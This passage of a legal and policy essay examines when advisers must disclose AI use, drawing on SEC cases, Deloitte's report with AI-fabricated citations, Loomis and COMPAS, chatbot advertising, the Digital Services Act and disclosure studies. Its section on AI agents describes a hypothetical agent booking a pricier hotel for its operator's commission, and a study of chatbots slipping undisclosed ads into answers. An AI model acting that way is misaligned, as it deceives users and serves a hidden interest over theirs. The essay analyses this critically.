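- It uses the previous day's prices, so there is a 30% chance that he will pay $200 more than he needs to. The expected loss is 0.30 × $200 = $60.
- It sometimes misreads a client's planned retirement date. There is a 2% chance that it has done so here, in which case the fund is unsuitable and he will lose about $40,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × $40,000 = $800.

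The misread date is one-fifteenth as likely as the stale price, but its expected cost is 13 times as high. A reasonable investor would probably want to hear about the misread date and might not care about the $60.

Neither figure shows whether the use of AI is material, because that depends on how the tool compares with an adviser working alone. If the adviser would make the same mistake with the retirement date in 1.5% of cases, the tool adds half a percentage point of risk, or an average loss of $200. If she would make it in 3% of cases, the tool saves the client $400 on average. He would then have little reason to object to the tool, but he would still benefit from hearing which date it had used, because he could correct a mistake in seconds. Courts don't apply a dollar threshold or expect calculations this precise, just as the UK Supreme Court refused to reduce medical risks to percentages.

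Silence about a material fact is not misleading unless there is a duty to speak, as the Supreme Court noted in *Basic*, so a company can often say nothing about merger talks. An investment adviser does have a duty to speak. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), an adviser had bought shares shortly before recommending them to clients, then sold them when the price rose. The Supreme Court held that advisers owe clients full and fair disclosure of all material facts. The regulator did not have to prove that the adviser intended to hurt clients or that they had lost money. As in *Moore*, the case about the doctor's undisclosed research interest, the clients were entitled to judge whether the advice served someone else's interests.

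Advisers registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must also give most clients a brochure describing their methods of analysis and the material risks of their main strategies. An adviser who relies heavily on AI to choose investments would probably have to describe that use in the brochure. A client could still learn that the firm uses AI without learning that AI produced a particular recommendation, as with the general notice that a Texas doctor may give under SB 1188.

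The SEC has already treated false claims about using AI, the opposite of undisclosed use, as important to investors. In March 2024 it announced settlements with two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. They paid $400,000 in total, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. If clients care whether an adviser falsely claims to use AI, it is harder to argue that they never care whether she uses it. But both firms had advertised that they used AI, and a fact can matter more to clients once a firm has given it as a reason to hire the firm.

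### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to review a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The review, published on July 4, 2025, found widespread problems, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*.

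Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that some of the works cited in the Deloitte report did not exist. He told the press that the 237-page document was "full of fabricated references" (Fortune, 2025). *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) describes errors including three academic references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. In October the department put a corrected version on its website, with more than a dozen false references and footnotes removed and the reference list rewritten.

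The corrected version also disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used generative AI. The new passage, quoted in *Deloitte is giving the Australian government a partial refund*, identified a set of tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The department held the licence for the tools, which ran on its cloud account. The department may therefore have known that Deloitte could use AI, but readers of the July version could not have known that Deloitte had used it. The new passage did not show which footnotes or findings the tools had helped to produce.

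Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee after confirming that some footnotes and references were wrong. CFO Dive puts the refund at more than A$97,000, or about 22% of the original contract. The refund is better evidence of what defective work can cost a consultant than of any duty to disclose AI use. A consultant who invented the same references without AI would also have owed the client an apology, and disclosing AI use in the July version would not have corrected them.

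The department said the corrections left the substance and recommendations unchanged, so a test that looked only at outcomes would treat the false references, and whatever had produced them, as immaterial. That test seems too narrow for a review meant to give a government independent assurance. Officials, courts and jobseekers would rely on the review's evidence as well as its conclusions, and an invented quotation from a judge could mislead someone who never read the recommendations. Readers who knew that AI had been used would also have had a reason to check the footnotes sooner.

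Agency law is little help in a case like this. Even under the American definition, a firm hired to write an independent review doesn't usually represent its client in dealings with others, so it may not be an agent. The client has to rely mainly on its contract, which can require the firm to get permission before using AI, list the parts of the work that AI contributed to, and check every citation.

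### What counts as minor use

Contracts and professional rules often leave advisers to judge which uses of AI are worth mentioning. Two studies from 2026 suggest that people who produce work consider fewer uses worth mentioning than the people who receive it do.

In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied freelancers who find work through online platforms. They interviewed 41 freelancers, surveyed another 100, and put similar questions to 145 clients. In the surveys, 53.8% of freelancers and 40.7% of clients thought freelancers did not need to disclose AI use. While 25.9% of clients expected freelancers to disclose it without being asked, 8.6% of freelancers said they would.

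Most of the freelancers who didn't tell clients they used AI thought it was too ordinary to mention, rather than fearing how clients would react. One compared disclosure to discussing with your boss which software you use to send emails. Nearly two-thirds also believed that clients could usually recognise AI-assisted work. Clients were much less sure, rating their own ability at 3.11 out of 5 on average. A freelancer may therefore take a client's silence as approval when the client hasn't noticed the use of AI.

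Freelancers and clients also disagreed about which uses were minor, though both included proofreading and grammar checks. Freelancers usually considered drafting emails minor too, but clients considered it major if the email was going to a customer or employer. Clients consistently treated generating ideas as major, while many freelancers thought it was minor if they used AI only for early brainstorming.

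Written policies did not remove the confusion. Hwang and colleagues showed the clients' policies to another 100 freelancers. When a policy allowed AI for some tasks, most clients thought disclosure was unnecessary, but about half the freelancers thought they should volunteer it. When a policy banned AI, clients wanted to hear about any violation, but freelancers often reasoned that disclosing one would only confirm their misconduct.

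These samples are small, and freelancers differ from their clients in more than their role. To address the second problem, Fang, Wen and Lee randomly assigned 727 US adults to imagine either reading or writing a text made with AI's help, such as a cover letter, a tutorial or a blog post (*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, 2026). Each participant read one description and answered yes or no to whether the writer needed to disclose using AI.

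Writers were less likely than readers to say yes. In the study's baseline case, where the writer could not have produced comparable work alone and had let the AI take the lead, writers' odds of saying yes were 79.7% lower. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so the percentage of writers saying yes was not lower by as much. For example, if 80% of readers had said yes, about 45% of writers would have.

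The gap nearly disappeared when the writer had a clear plan and steered the AI towards it. In those cases, readers thought disclosure less necessary and writers thought it slightly more necessary. Both groups were more likely to want disclosure when the writer had copied the AI's text with few changes, or could not have written something similar without it. Neither the writer's effort nor the purpose of the text made a significant difference.

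Nobody in this experiment was paying for advice, so the size of the gap may be different for lawyers or financial advisers. But the pattern is a problem for any rule that relies on advisers to judge what matters. Readers and writers disagreed most when the writer followed the AI's lead. A lawyer who adopts a system's prediction as her own is in a similar position, and she may be the person least inclined to think that her client needs to know.

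Under section 8.11, the lawyer has to consider what this client would want to know, and she could easily guess wrong. About three-quarters of the clients in the freelance study did not expect to be told about AI use unprompted, so she can't assume that the chef wants to hear about all of it. She could ask him when he hires her. Asking whether he minds "minor" uses of AI probably wouldn't help much, since they may disagree about what counts as minor. She would learn more by asking whether he wants to be told if she uses AI to predict how his trial would end.

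## Whether the medical standards carry over to other advice and to automated recommendations

The chef deciding whether to settle his lawsuit has a good deal in common with Cohen's prostate patient. Each has to make a choice, and each relies on an adviser who consulted software without mentioning it. The case for applying informed-consent law outside medicine depends on resemblances like these. Spelled out, it has five premises:

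1. The person has a choice to make.
2. The adviser knows something relevant that the person doesn't.
3. Telling him could change what he chooses.
4. He trusts the adviser to act in his interests.
5. He has a remedy if the adviser fails to tell him.

If all five are true, the argument goes, the adviser should have to disclose whatever a reasonable person in the advised person's position would find significant, as doctors must in about half of American states.

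Trust explains why the adviser has to volunteer the information. Sellers don't usually have to mention every fact that might put a buyer off. In *Canterbury*, the D.C. Circuit held doctors to a higher standard partly because patients depend on them in a way that buyers don't depend on sellers. The premise about remedies matters less to whether a duty exists, though a duty that nobody can enforce may not change what advisers do.

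The table shows how well the premises fit the chef, a man who was refused a bank loan, and someone who asks a chatbot which hotel to book.

| Premise | Chef advised by a lawyer | Man refused a loan | User of a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a choice | Yes | No, the bank decided | Yes |
| Lacks relevant knowledge | Yes, he doesn't know about the prediction | Yes, he may not know about the score or the data behind it | Yes, but he already knows that AI is involved |
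| Telling could change the choice | Yes | No, but it could help him challenge the refusal | Yes, if someone paid for the recommendation |
| Relation of trust | Yes | No | He may trust it, but the company may owe him no duty of loyalty |
| Remedy | Lawsuit or professional discipline | Correction, and sometimes a new decision | Mostly action by a regulator |

### Clients who choose on professional advice

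The chef's case fits the argument well, but he would have trouble winning a lawsuit. If he accepted the $60,000 and later learned about the software, he would have to show that he would have refused the offer and then done better at trial. That is at least as hard as showing that a patient would have refused surgery. The lawyer's regulator could discipline her without this proof.

Advisers can make some choices for their clients. Under American rules of professional conduct, a client decides whether to settle, but his lawyer has more control over how to pursue the case, such as which precedents to cite. An investor may also let an adviser trade without asking him each time. A client who has handed over a choice is a little like a patient under anaesthetic, who isn't consulted about each incision. The client can still decide whether to keep the adviser, and agency law requires her to tell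 him facts that are material to her work even when he has nothing to approve.

The medical rules' focus on what matters to the person who has to choose is worth borrowing, but carrying the rules over whole would be a mistake. Most American courts limit informed consent to the treatment, its risks and the alternatives, which is why the prostate patient has such a weak claim. If a court applied this limit to the chef, his lawyer would have to tell him the risks of going to trial but not where she got her estimate of them, which would leave him worse off than he is under agency law.

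Some clients also need a legal rule less than patients do. A large company can refuse to hire a law firm that won't report its use of AI, but an individual client like the chef may hire only one lawyer in his life and is unlikely to know what to ask for.

### People about whom someone else decides

Suppose a bank refuses a man a loan because software gave him a low score. The refusal leaves him nothing to consent to, and the bank was not acting on his behalf. But learning about the score might help him discover that the software counted another man's debts as his, so that he could correct the record and apply again.

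He did have a choice before he applied, because he could have gone to another bank. A notice on the application form could help him make that choice, but only if some banks lend without such software.

A rejected loan applicant mainly needs to challenge the result, so the most useful disclosure comes after the refusal and gives the bank's reasons and the data behind them. Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled rejected applicants to the lender's specific reasons, whether a loan officer or a program produced them. Applicants don't have to show that a reasonable borrower would care that software was used. Colorado's new notices also give reasons after an adverse decision, and they describe the software's role.

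### A risk score at sentencing

Wisconsin prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit further crimes. It rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge told him so and ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, his record and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

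Loomis knew about the scores but complained that he couldn't test them, because Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld his sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices reasoned that he could check the answers to 21 questions about his history, such as how many times the police had arrested him (12), and could argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. That would help a defendant whose record contains a mistake, though it does little for one who accepts that he has 12 arrests but thinks the program gives arrests too much weight.

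The court restricted how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether he can safely live under supervision in the community. A judge who considers a score must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has not revealed how the program weighs its factors;
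- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and can't pick out a high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has completed a study checking the program against Wisconsin's population;
- Northpointe developed the program for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and sentencing was not its purpose.

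The warnings are addressed to the judge, although Loomis was the one going to prison. The judge was in something like a patient's position, because he had to make the choice and was relying on a source whose workings he didn't know. Loomis needed a way to challenge the score, and the warnings would help a defendant only indirectly, by giving his lawyer arguments the judge has already read.

The case also shows how a court may treat influence when the decision-maker denies it. At a later hearing, the judge said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The justices accepted this and concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight. They also had the sentencing record, which included his other reasons. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

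But the judge had also said that the scores "reinforced" his view of Loomis. They may have made him surer of a sentence he already favoured, or been one of several sufficient reasons for it. The court set both possibilities aside by asking only whether the sentence would have changed. It also relied on an account of his own reasoning that the judge gave after Loomis's challenge. Glickman and Sharot's experiments suggest that such an account can be sincere but wrong.

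Two justices joined the result but wanted clearer rules. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS, meaning weigh it with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. The distinction is sensible but would be hard to enforce, because a judge who did either could give the same explanation for the sentence. Justice Abrahamson, who had written the opinion about Kokemoor's inexperience, would have required judges to discuss the program's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also admitted that the court didn't understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused a brief from Northpointe.

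### Recommendations that come straight from software

Someone who asks a chatbot which hotel to book doesn't need to be told that AI is involved. But he may not know that a hotel paid to appear in the answer, or that the company set the system to favour hotels that pay it a commission. His situation is more like that of the patient in *Moore*, whose doctor had an undisclosed research interest, than that of Cohen's prostate patient.

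The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, set out its test for deceptive omissions in a policy statement (FTC, 1983). An omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably and if it is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product. When a company targets a particular group, such as terminally ill people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. It presumes that some facts are material, including those about cost and safety. For other facts, it may want evidence, such as a survey or proof that people pay more for a product with the feature in question.

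The FTC's standard resembles the reasonable-patient standard but is easier to satisfy in one respect. The FTC doesn't need to find a consumer whom the company actually deceived. It considers consumers injured if they would have chosen differently, so it doesn't have to prove the kind of physical harm that an informed-consent claim requires.

It is narrower in another respect, because a company doesn't have to volunteer every fact that would help its customers. Silence is deceptive only if it makes a claim, a practice or a reasonable expectation misleading. A chatbot user who reads that a hotel is "the best match for your trip" would reasonably assume the system had matched it to his needs. If the hotel appeared first because of its commission, silence about the commission would probably mislead him. He would have a weaker complaint about a list headed "sponsored hotels". The FTC (2016) has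 applied the same test to advertisements that don't look like advertising.

Automated investment services, often called robo-advisers, are closer to medicine, because a firm that is legally an investment adviser owes its clients a duty of loyalty even if software picks the investments. In 2017 guidance, the SEC suggested that robo-advisers explain the assumptions and limits of their algorithms and any conflicts of interest involving outside companies. In the SEC's example, another company supplies the algorithm at a discount, and the algorithm steers clients into products that earn that company a fee.

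The SEC's 2022 case against three Charles Schwab subsidiaries shows that even when everyone knows software is choosing the investments, whose interests shaped its choices can be material. Schwab advertised a robo-adviser with no advisory fee. The service kept part of each client's money in cash, and Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions this would earn clients less for the same risk. Schwab's bank lent the cash out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. A client could have known how much cash he held without knowing whose interests had helped set the amount. The subsidiaries paid $187 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

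### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising has now reached general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI planned to start showing ads in ChatGPT across Europe in late August 2026, according to *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (Euronews, 2026). *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees the ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost versions. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI allows some ads for health and financial products and changed its ad rules four times between March and August. A human adviser on health or finance would often have a legal duty to disclose her interests.

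It matters whether the advertiser pays for space beside the answer or for influence over the answer itself. A picture in GadgetBond's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Ads in 31 European markets* (2026) shows advice on choosing a coffee machine, followed by a labelled ad for one. The user can see from the label that it is an ad, which is what he most needs to know about it. When OpenAI announced its plans for advertising, it said ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. The FTC presumes that express claims like this are material, so if a company broke such a promise, the FTC would not need a survey to show that users cared.

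Paid influence on the answer itself would be harder for users to detect. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) describe their study of chatbots that included undisclosed ads in their responses. Many participants said that the AI had influenced their decisions. As the title suggests, people can know that an AI influenced them and still not notice that they are reading an ad. For these participants, a notice that "AI helped shape this recommendation" would have been accurate but nearly useless.

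### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Recommender system transparency*, requires online platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Unlike the FTC's approach, this rule would require a hotel site whose ranking depended heavily on commissions to disclose that, whether or not its silence would mislead anyone.

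The duty covers how the system works in general, so a user could learn that commissions are among the main criteria but not whether a commission put a particular hotel at the top of his list. He would still know enough to look at hotels further down.

ChatGPT may be exempt from this duty because the EU classifies it as a search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine at the end of August 2026, the first time it had put an AI chatbot in that category. The law firm Freshfields points out that Article 27's rule on terms and conditions does not apply to search engines.

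Other duties apply to very large search engines, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with them, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI must assess the risks its service creates for society, and the Council of the EU's text of the Act requires the assessment to cover systems that recommend content and select advertisements. The assessment will be more informative to regulators than to a person reading an answer.

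Article 38, which appears in Prighter's *Recommender systems*, also requires very large search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. It is unclear whether a chatbot that names three hotels in conversation is using a recommender system under the Act. Even if it is, a user who turned profiling off could still get a recommendation that a hotel had paid for.

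### When an AI agent makes the purchase

A personal AI agent can book a hotel as well as recommend one. Suppose a user asks his agent for a room near a conference. The agent finds two similar rooms, one at $180 and one at $190. The more expensive hotel pays the company behind the agent a 10% commission, and the agent books that room. The user pays $10 more than he needed to, and the company receives $19. He never saw the cheaper room, so he had no choice to make and no reason to suspect a problem.

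A warning at the moment of choice doesn't work here, because the user has delegated the choice. He needs to know about commissions when he sets up the agent, and perhaps needs a way to forbid bookings that pay one. He might also want a record of the options it rejected. Settings can matter even when they benefit no one else. An agent that always prefers refundable rooms might cost him more than the commission did, and he could change the setting if he knew about it.

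The law of agency, though a natural choice, may not cover automated recommendations, because software is not a legal agent and the company that runs it may deny being one, as Priceline did successfully. The duty of candour proposed in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* would close this gap. Noam Kolt, in work on governing AI agents, argues that disclosure duties are also harder to apply when people can't easily interpret an AI model's decisions. A company can readily disclose that it takes commissions but may be unable to determine whether one changed a particular booking, so a duty that depended on proof of influence would be easy to avoid. The rule in *Moore* doesn't have this problem because it requires no such proof.

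### The case for one general standard

A single rule might cover the chef, the borrower and the chatbot user. It would require anyone who uses AI to advise people or make decisions about them to disclose what a reasonable recipient would find significant.

The best argument for a general standard is that companies can move between legal categories more easily than doctors can. The same chatbot may act as a search engine, a shop assistant and a financial adviser in one conversation. If each role had its own rule, a company would have a reason to claim whichever role required the least disclosure. A general standard would also cover new products that legislators had not anticipated.

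The FTC's experience shows that such a standard can work across very different trades. Its 1983 statement draws on cases about mouthwash, encyclopaedias, land sales and weight-loss products. The same test can give different results for different audiences, so a claim may be acceptable when made to doctors but not when made to dying patients. The FTC can also act on some statements of opinion, including those that misrepresent their basis. The same reasoning would apply to a lawyer who presented a program's prediction as her own judgment.

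In a 2016 lecture, Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed treating the operators of algorithms and AI agents as "information fiduciaries", who owe their users and customers duties of good faith like those that doctors and lawyers owe. He thought operators owed the wider public a different duty, not to make other people bear the harm their algorithms cause. His view therefore supports a common standard for the chef and the chatbot user, but not for the borrower.

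### The case for separate standards

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that disclosure should vary with the audience, the type of information and the context. The paper covers systems that make consequential decisions, and it distinguishes the people a system makes decisions about from the public and from competing companies. Each group can use different information, and disclosure to each carries different risks.

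Gaming is a risk that hardly arises for the chef. Suppose a bank's software marks people down for having many credit cards. If the bank discloses this, applicants may close some cards and get loans they would otherwise have been denied. Some of them won't repay, but others will, and the software would have been wrong to reject them. Cofone and Strandburg count only the first group as gaming the system, and think companies exaggerate the danger. Gaming is a serious problem only if the software relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the bank wants to know, and applicants can easily change the relevant characteristic and raise their scores without becoming better borrowers.

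They would therefore start by requiring the bank to disclose how often its system makes errors, such as rejecting people who would have repaid, and whether it makes them more often for some groups. These figures don't help anyone cheat and reveal no trade secrets. If error rates differed between groups, the bank would have to justify the difference or disclose more.

Lina Khan and David Pozen gave another reason for separate rules when they criticised Balkin's proposal in 2019. They doubted that a company that earns its money from advertising could be loyal to its users the way a doctor is to patients, because its business depends on a conflict of interest. If they are right, telling users about the conflict may be less effective than forbidding some kinds of paid influence.

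There is also evidence that disclosure designed for one audience can leave out what matters to another. US companies must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these disclosures with 1,901 incidents in which AI had caused harm. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which systems failed or came under attack, but for only 2% of incidents involving harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. This is a good reason not to let a company's duty to investors substitute for a duty to anyone else. It is weaker evidence against a general standard, because what had to be disclosed to a borrower would then depend on what a reasonable borrower would want to know.

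The general standard could probably cover the borrower too, if "significant" meant significant to anything he could do with the information, including appealing or correcting an error. The FTC's definition of materiality already refers to conduct as well as choice. But some important facts are of little use to any one recipient. In *Loomis*, the justices cited an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Florida, which found that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants than white ones as high risk. Northpointe disputed the finding. No defendant could have discovered such a pattern from his own scores, however fully the court had explained them. Finding it required comparing thousands of cases, and a duty owed only to individual recipients would not have given anyone the data to do that.

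## What disclosure does, and how to scale it

The case for a duty to tell people about AI depends on whether telling them does some good. Lawmakers have more reason to require a notice if patients use it to catch a mistake or find another doctor than if it only worries them or they never read it. Researchers have mostly studied the simpler question of whether people trust someone less once they know that person used AI.

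### How much trust people lose

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trust someone less after learning that they used AI. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and however it was worded. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was very accurate, but it did not disappear. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to people seeing work done with AI as less legitimate. However, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of how much detail news readers get about AI use, found that only some disclosures reduced trust.

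Patients seem to react mildly when they learn that AI wrote a message. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in late 2023. Participants read replies that either doctors or ChatGPT had written to imaginary patients who wanted a prescription refilled, asked about a side effect, or had a scan showing a possible cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each reply a statement that a clinician had written it, a statement that AI had, or no statement, so some of the statements were false.

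On a five-point scale, people were 0.30 points more satisfied with the replies ChatGPT had written. But telling people that AI wrote a reply lowered their satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with telling them a clinician wrote it, and by 0.09 points compared with telling them nothing. This drop in satisfaction did not vary significantly with the seriousness of the patient's problem.

The researchers found no sign that the effect of the statement depended on who had really written the reply, so we can add the two effects. An honestly labelled AI reply would score about 0.17 points higher (0.30 − 0.13) than an honestly labelled doctor's reply. A hospital that switched to AI drafts and disclosed it might therefore have slightly more satisfied patients. This is only a rough guide, because the participants were volunteers rating imaginary messages, and those who responded were older and better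 educated than those who did not.

In a follow-up survey, the most popular of five disclosures was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That wording would be misleading if software wrote the message and the doctor only approved it. Hospitals that choose a notice based on what makes patients comfortable may understate what the AI did.

Evidence also comes from people spending their own money. Since August 2023, the crowdfunding site Kickstarter has required creators to disclose whether and how they used AI, and has shown their answers on each project's page. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) studied 35,832 projects that ended in the year or so before or after the policy began. It compared how funding changed for AI-related projects with how it changed for other projects over the same period. By this measure, the policy reduced the money that AI-related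 projects raised by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%.

It is hard to know how much of this fall the notices caused. Wang and Liang identified AI-related projects by searching for words such as "machine learning" and "ChatGPT". About 15% of all projects matched, but only about 6% of the projects that ended after the policy change disclosed using AI, so many AI-related projects probably had no notice for backers to react to. If only the projects with notices lost funding, the average fall across AI-related projects understates their loss. If backers were losing interest in AI products anyway, the average overstates the effect of the notices, although funding for AI-related and other projects had followed similar trends before the policy.

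Backers also seem to have paid attention to the content of the notices. Disclosure hurt projects more when AI had produced most of the main work, and less when creators explained AI's role clearly and sincerely. Very enthusiastic disclosures increased the harm. People's willingness to pledge money followed the same pattern in four randomised online experiments.

### When losing trust is a reasonable response

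A fall in trust is a drawback of disclosure only if the adviser deserved the trust. Suppose the chef trusts his lawyer's advice to settle because he thinks she worked out his chances from her own experience. If he trusts it less on learning that she copied a program's prediction, he has corrected a mistake. Disclosure is supposed to let him then ask how she checked the prediction, or get a second opinion.

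People who aren't told that AI wrote a message may wrongly believe a human did. In the Duke study, patients responded about the same way to a reply with no authorship statement as to one that named a clinician as the author. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human wrote a message unless told otherwise. They argue that patients have a right to know where their information comes from, even if disclosure leaves them a little less satisfied.

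But people don't necessarily lose the right amount of trust. The Duke participants rated replies attributed to AI lower whether or not AI had written them, so they were reacting to the label rather than the reply's quality. A patient who reacted this way to advice from a very accurate system might turn down good treatment. The Kickstarter backers were more discriminating, and their reactions depended on how much AI had done and how well the creator explained it. This is a reason to tell people what the AI did and how well it works, not just that it was involved.

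Disclosure can also put honest advisers at a disadvantage. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* reports that people lose more trust when their AI use is discovered later than when they disclose it. Whether an adviser gains by staying silent depends on her chance of getting caught. Suppose a consultant loses 10 points of a client's trust if she admits using AI and 25 if she is found out. If the chance of discovery is 20%, she loses only 5 points on average by staying silent (0.20 × 25). Disclosure preserves more trust on average only when the chance of discovery exceeds 40%.

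A compulsory disclosure rule would not prevent the loss of trust, but if enforced, it would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by not disclosing. Nobody yet knows whether the loss of trust will shrink as people get used to AI.

### Advisers who have given a warning

Disclosure may change the advice as well as the reaction to it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed this with advisers who had a financial conflict of interest. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. Of 147 students, some acted as advisers while others estimated the value of coins in jars. Advisers examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and made a guess. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses, and so did some advisers, but other advisers earned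 more when the guess was too high.

| | Adviser paid for accurate guesses | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested values $3.32 above their own private estimates when the estimators didn't know about the conflict, and $7.10 above when they did. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4, but the gap between the suggestions and the estimators' guesses grew by only about $2.50, so the estimators did not discount the advice enough. Their average guess was almost exactly right when the conflict was disclosed, but only because students tended to underestimate the coins' value to begin with. Individual guesses were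 further off.

Cain gives two reasons why advisers may exaggerate more when they disclose a conflict of interest. They may expect people to discount their advice and exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel entitled to exaggerate because they have given fair warning, which Cain calls moral licensing. A second experiment, with 261 people, used house prices, which participants could judge better. Advisers with a conflict suggested an average of $236,137 when it was undisclosed and $255,394 when they had to disclose it. Those without a conflict suggested about $204,500.

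In other experiments, disclosing a conflict helped. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, respond that many of these experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. It is harder to know how far to discount biased advice from a doctor who sincerely believes it.

A doctor who mentions AI usually has no financial reason to exaggerate, so the first explanation doesn't apply. Moral licensing might apply, if telling the patient about the software made her feel less responsible for checking it. The coin and house experiments did not test this possibility, but it is close to Hatherley's worry that disclosure lets doctors and hospitals avoid responsibility.

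Disclosure could also have the opposite effect. In *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, Gerke and Simon (2025) point out that doctors who don't have to disclose a tool's risks have less incentive to learn about them. A doctor who expects questions about a system has some reason to find out how often it is wrong.

### Notices that patients don't read

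The Duke participants read a short message and answered questions about it, but a real patient may get the notice in a pile of forms. Spector-Bagdady and London write in Bioethics Today that consent forms have become so long and complex that patients rarely read or understand them. Patients who do read them often have to accept the terms or go elsewhere for care.

Adding notices makes each one easier to miss. If a hospital lists 30 AI tools on an intake form, a patient is unlikely to notice the one that will decide how long he waits for a scan. A single sentence about that tool might be more useful to him than the whole list, especially if he hears it while he can still do something about the delay.

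Even people who read a warning may not be able to act on it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The suggested figures strongly affected their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. A patient who hears that AI influenced his doctor's advice may not know how to correct for it, unless he can get an independent opinion.

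### Three ways to decide how much to say

Michelle Mello and her Stanford colleagues Char and Xu propose that hospitals set a policy for each tool, choosing whether to ask for the patient's consent, tell him, or do neither. Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, gives the two questions on which the choice depends:

- How great is the risk of physical harm? This includes how likely the tool's errors are to reach patients and how serious the results could be.
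- Can the patient do anything useful with the information, such as opting out or changing his behaviour to protect his interests?

The framework covers tools that a human oversees. When a hospital discloses one, Mello recommends explaining what the tool does, roughly how it works, the clinician's role, why the hospital thinks it improves care, how the hospital monitors it, and any choice the patient has. The Greenwall Foundation says hospitals should still be open about using a tool when patients don't need to hear about it during their care.

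The bioethicists Susannah Rose and Devora Shapiro published a different framework in the medical journal *CHEST* in 2024, which also sorts tools by whether they need formal consent, only a notice, or neither. Ohio University's *Heritage College of Osteopathic Medicine researcher tackles ethics of AI* (2024) lists its five criteria: how independently the AI makes decisions, how far it departs from established practice, whether it interacts with patients, how much risk it adds, and how hard it would be to notify patients or get their consent. Hospitals use a scoring system to combine these criteria.

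Rose also told Kusterbeck, who was writing for the healthcare publisher Relias Media, that patients may not need a notice if the AI doesn't change their care. She and Shapiro recommend formal consent if the tool would significantly change the treatment plan.

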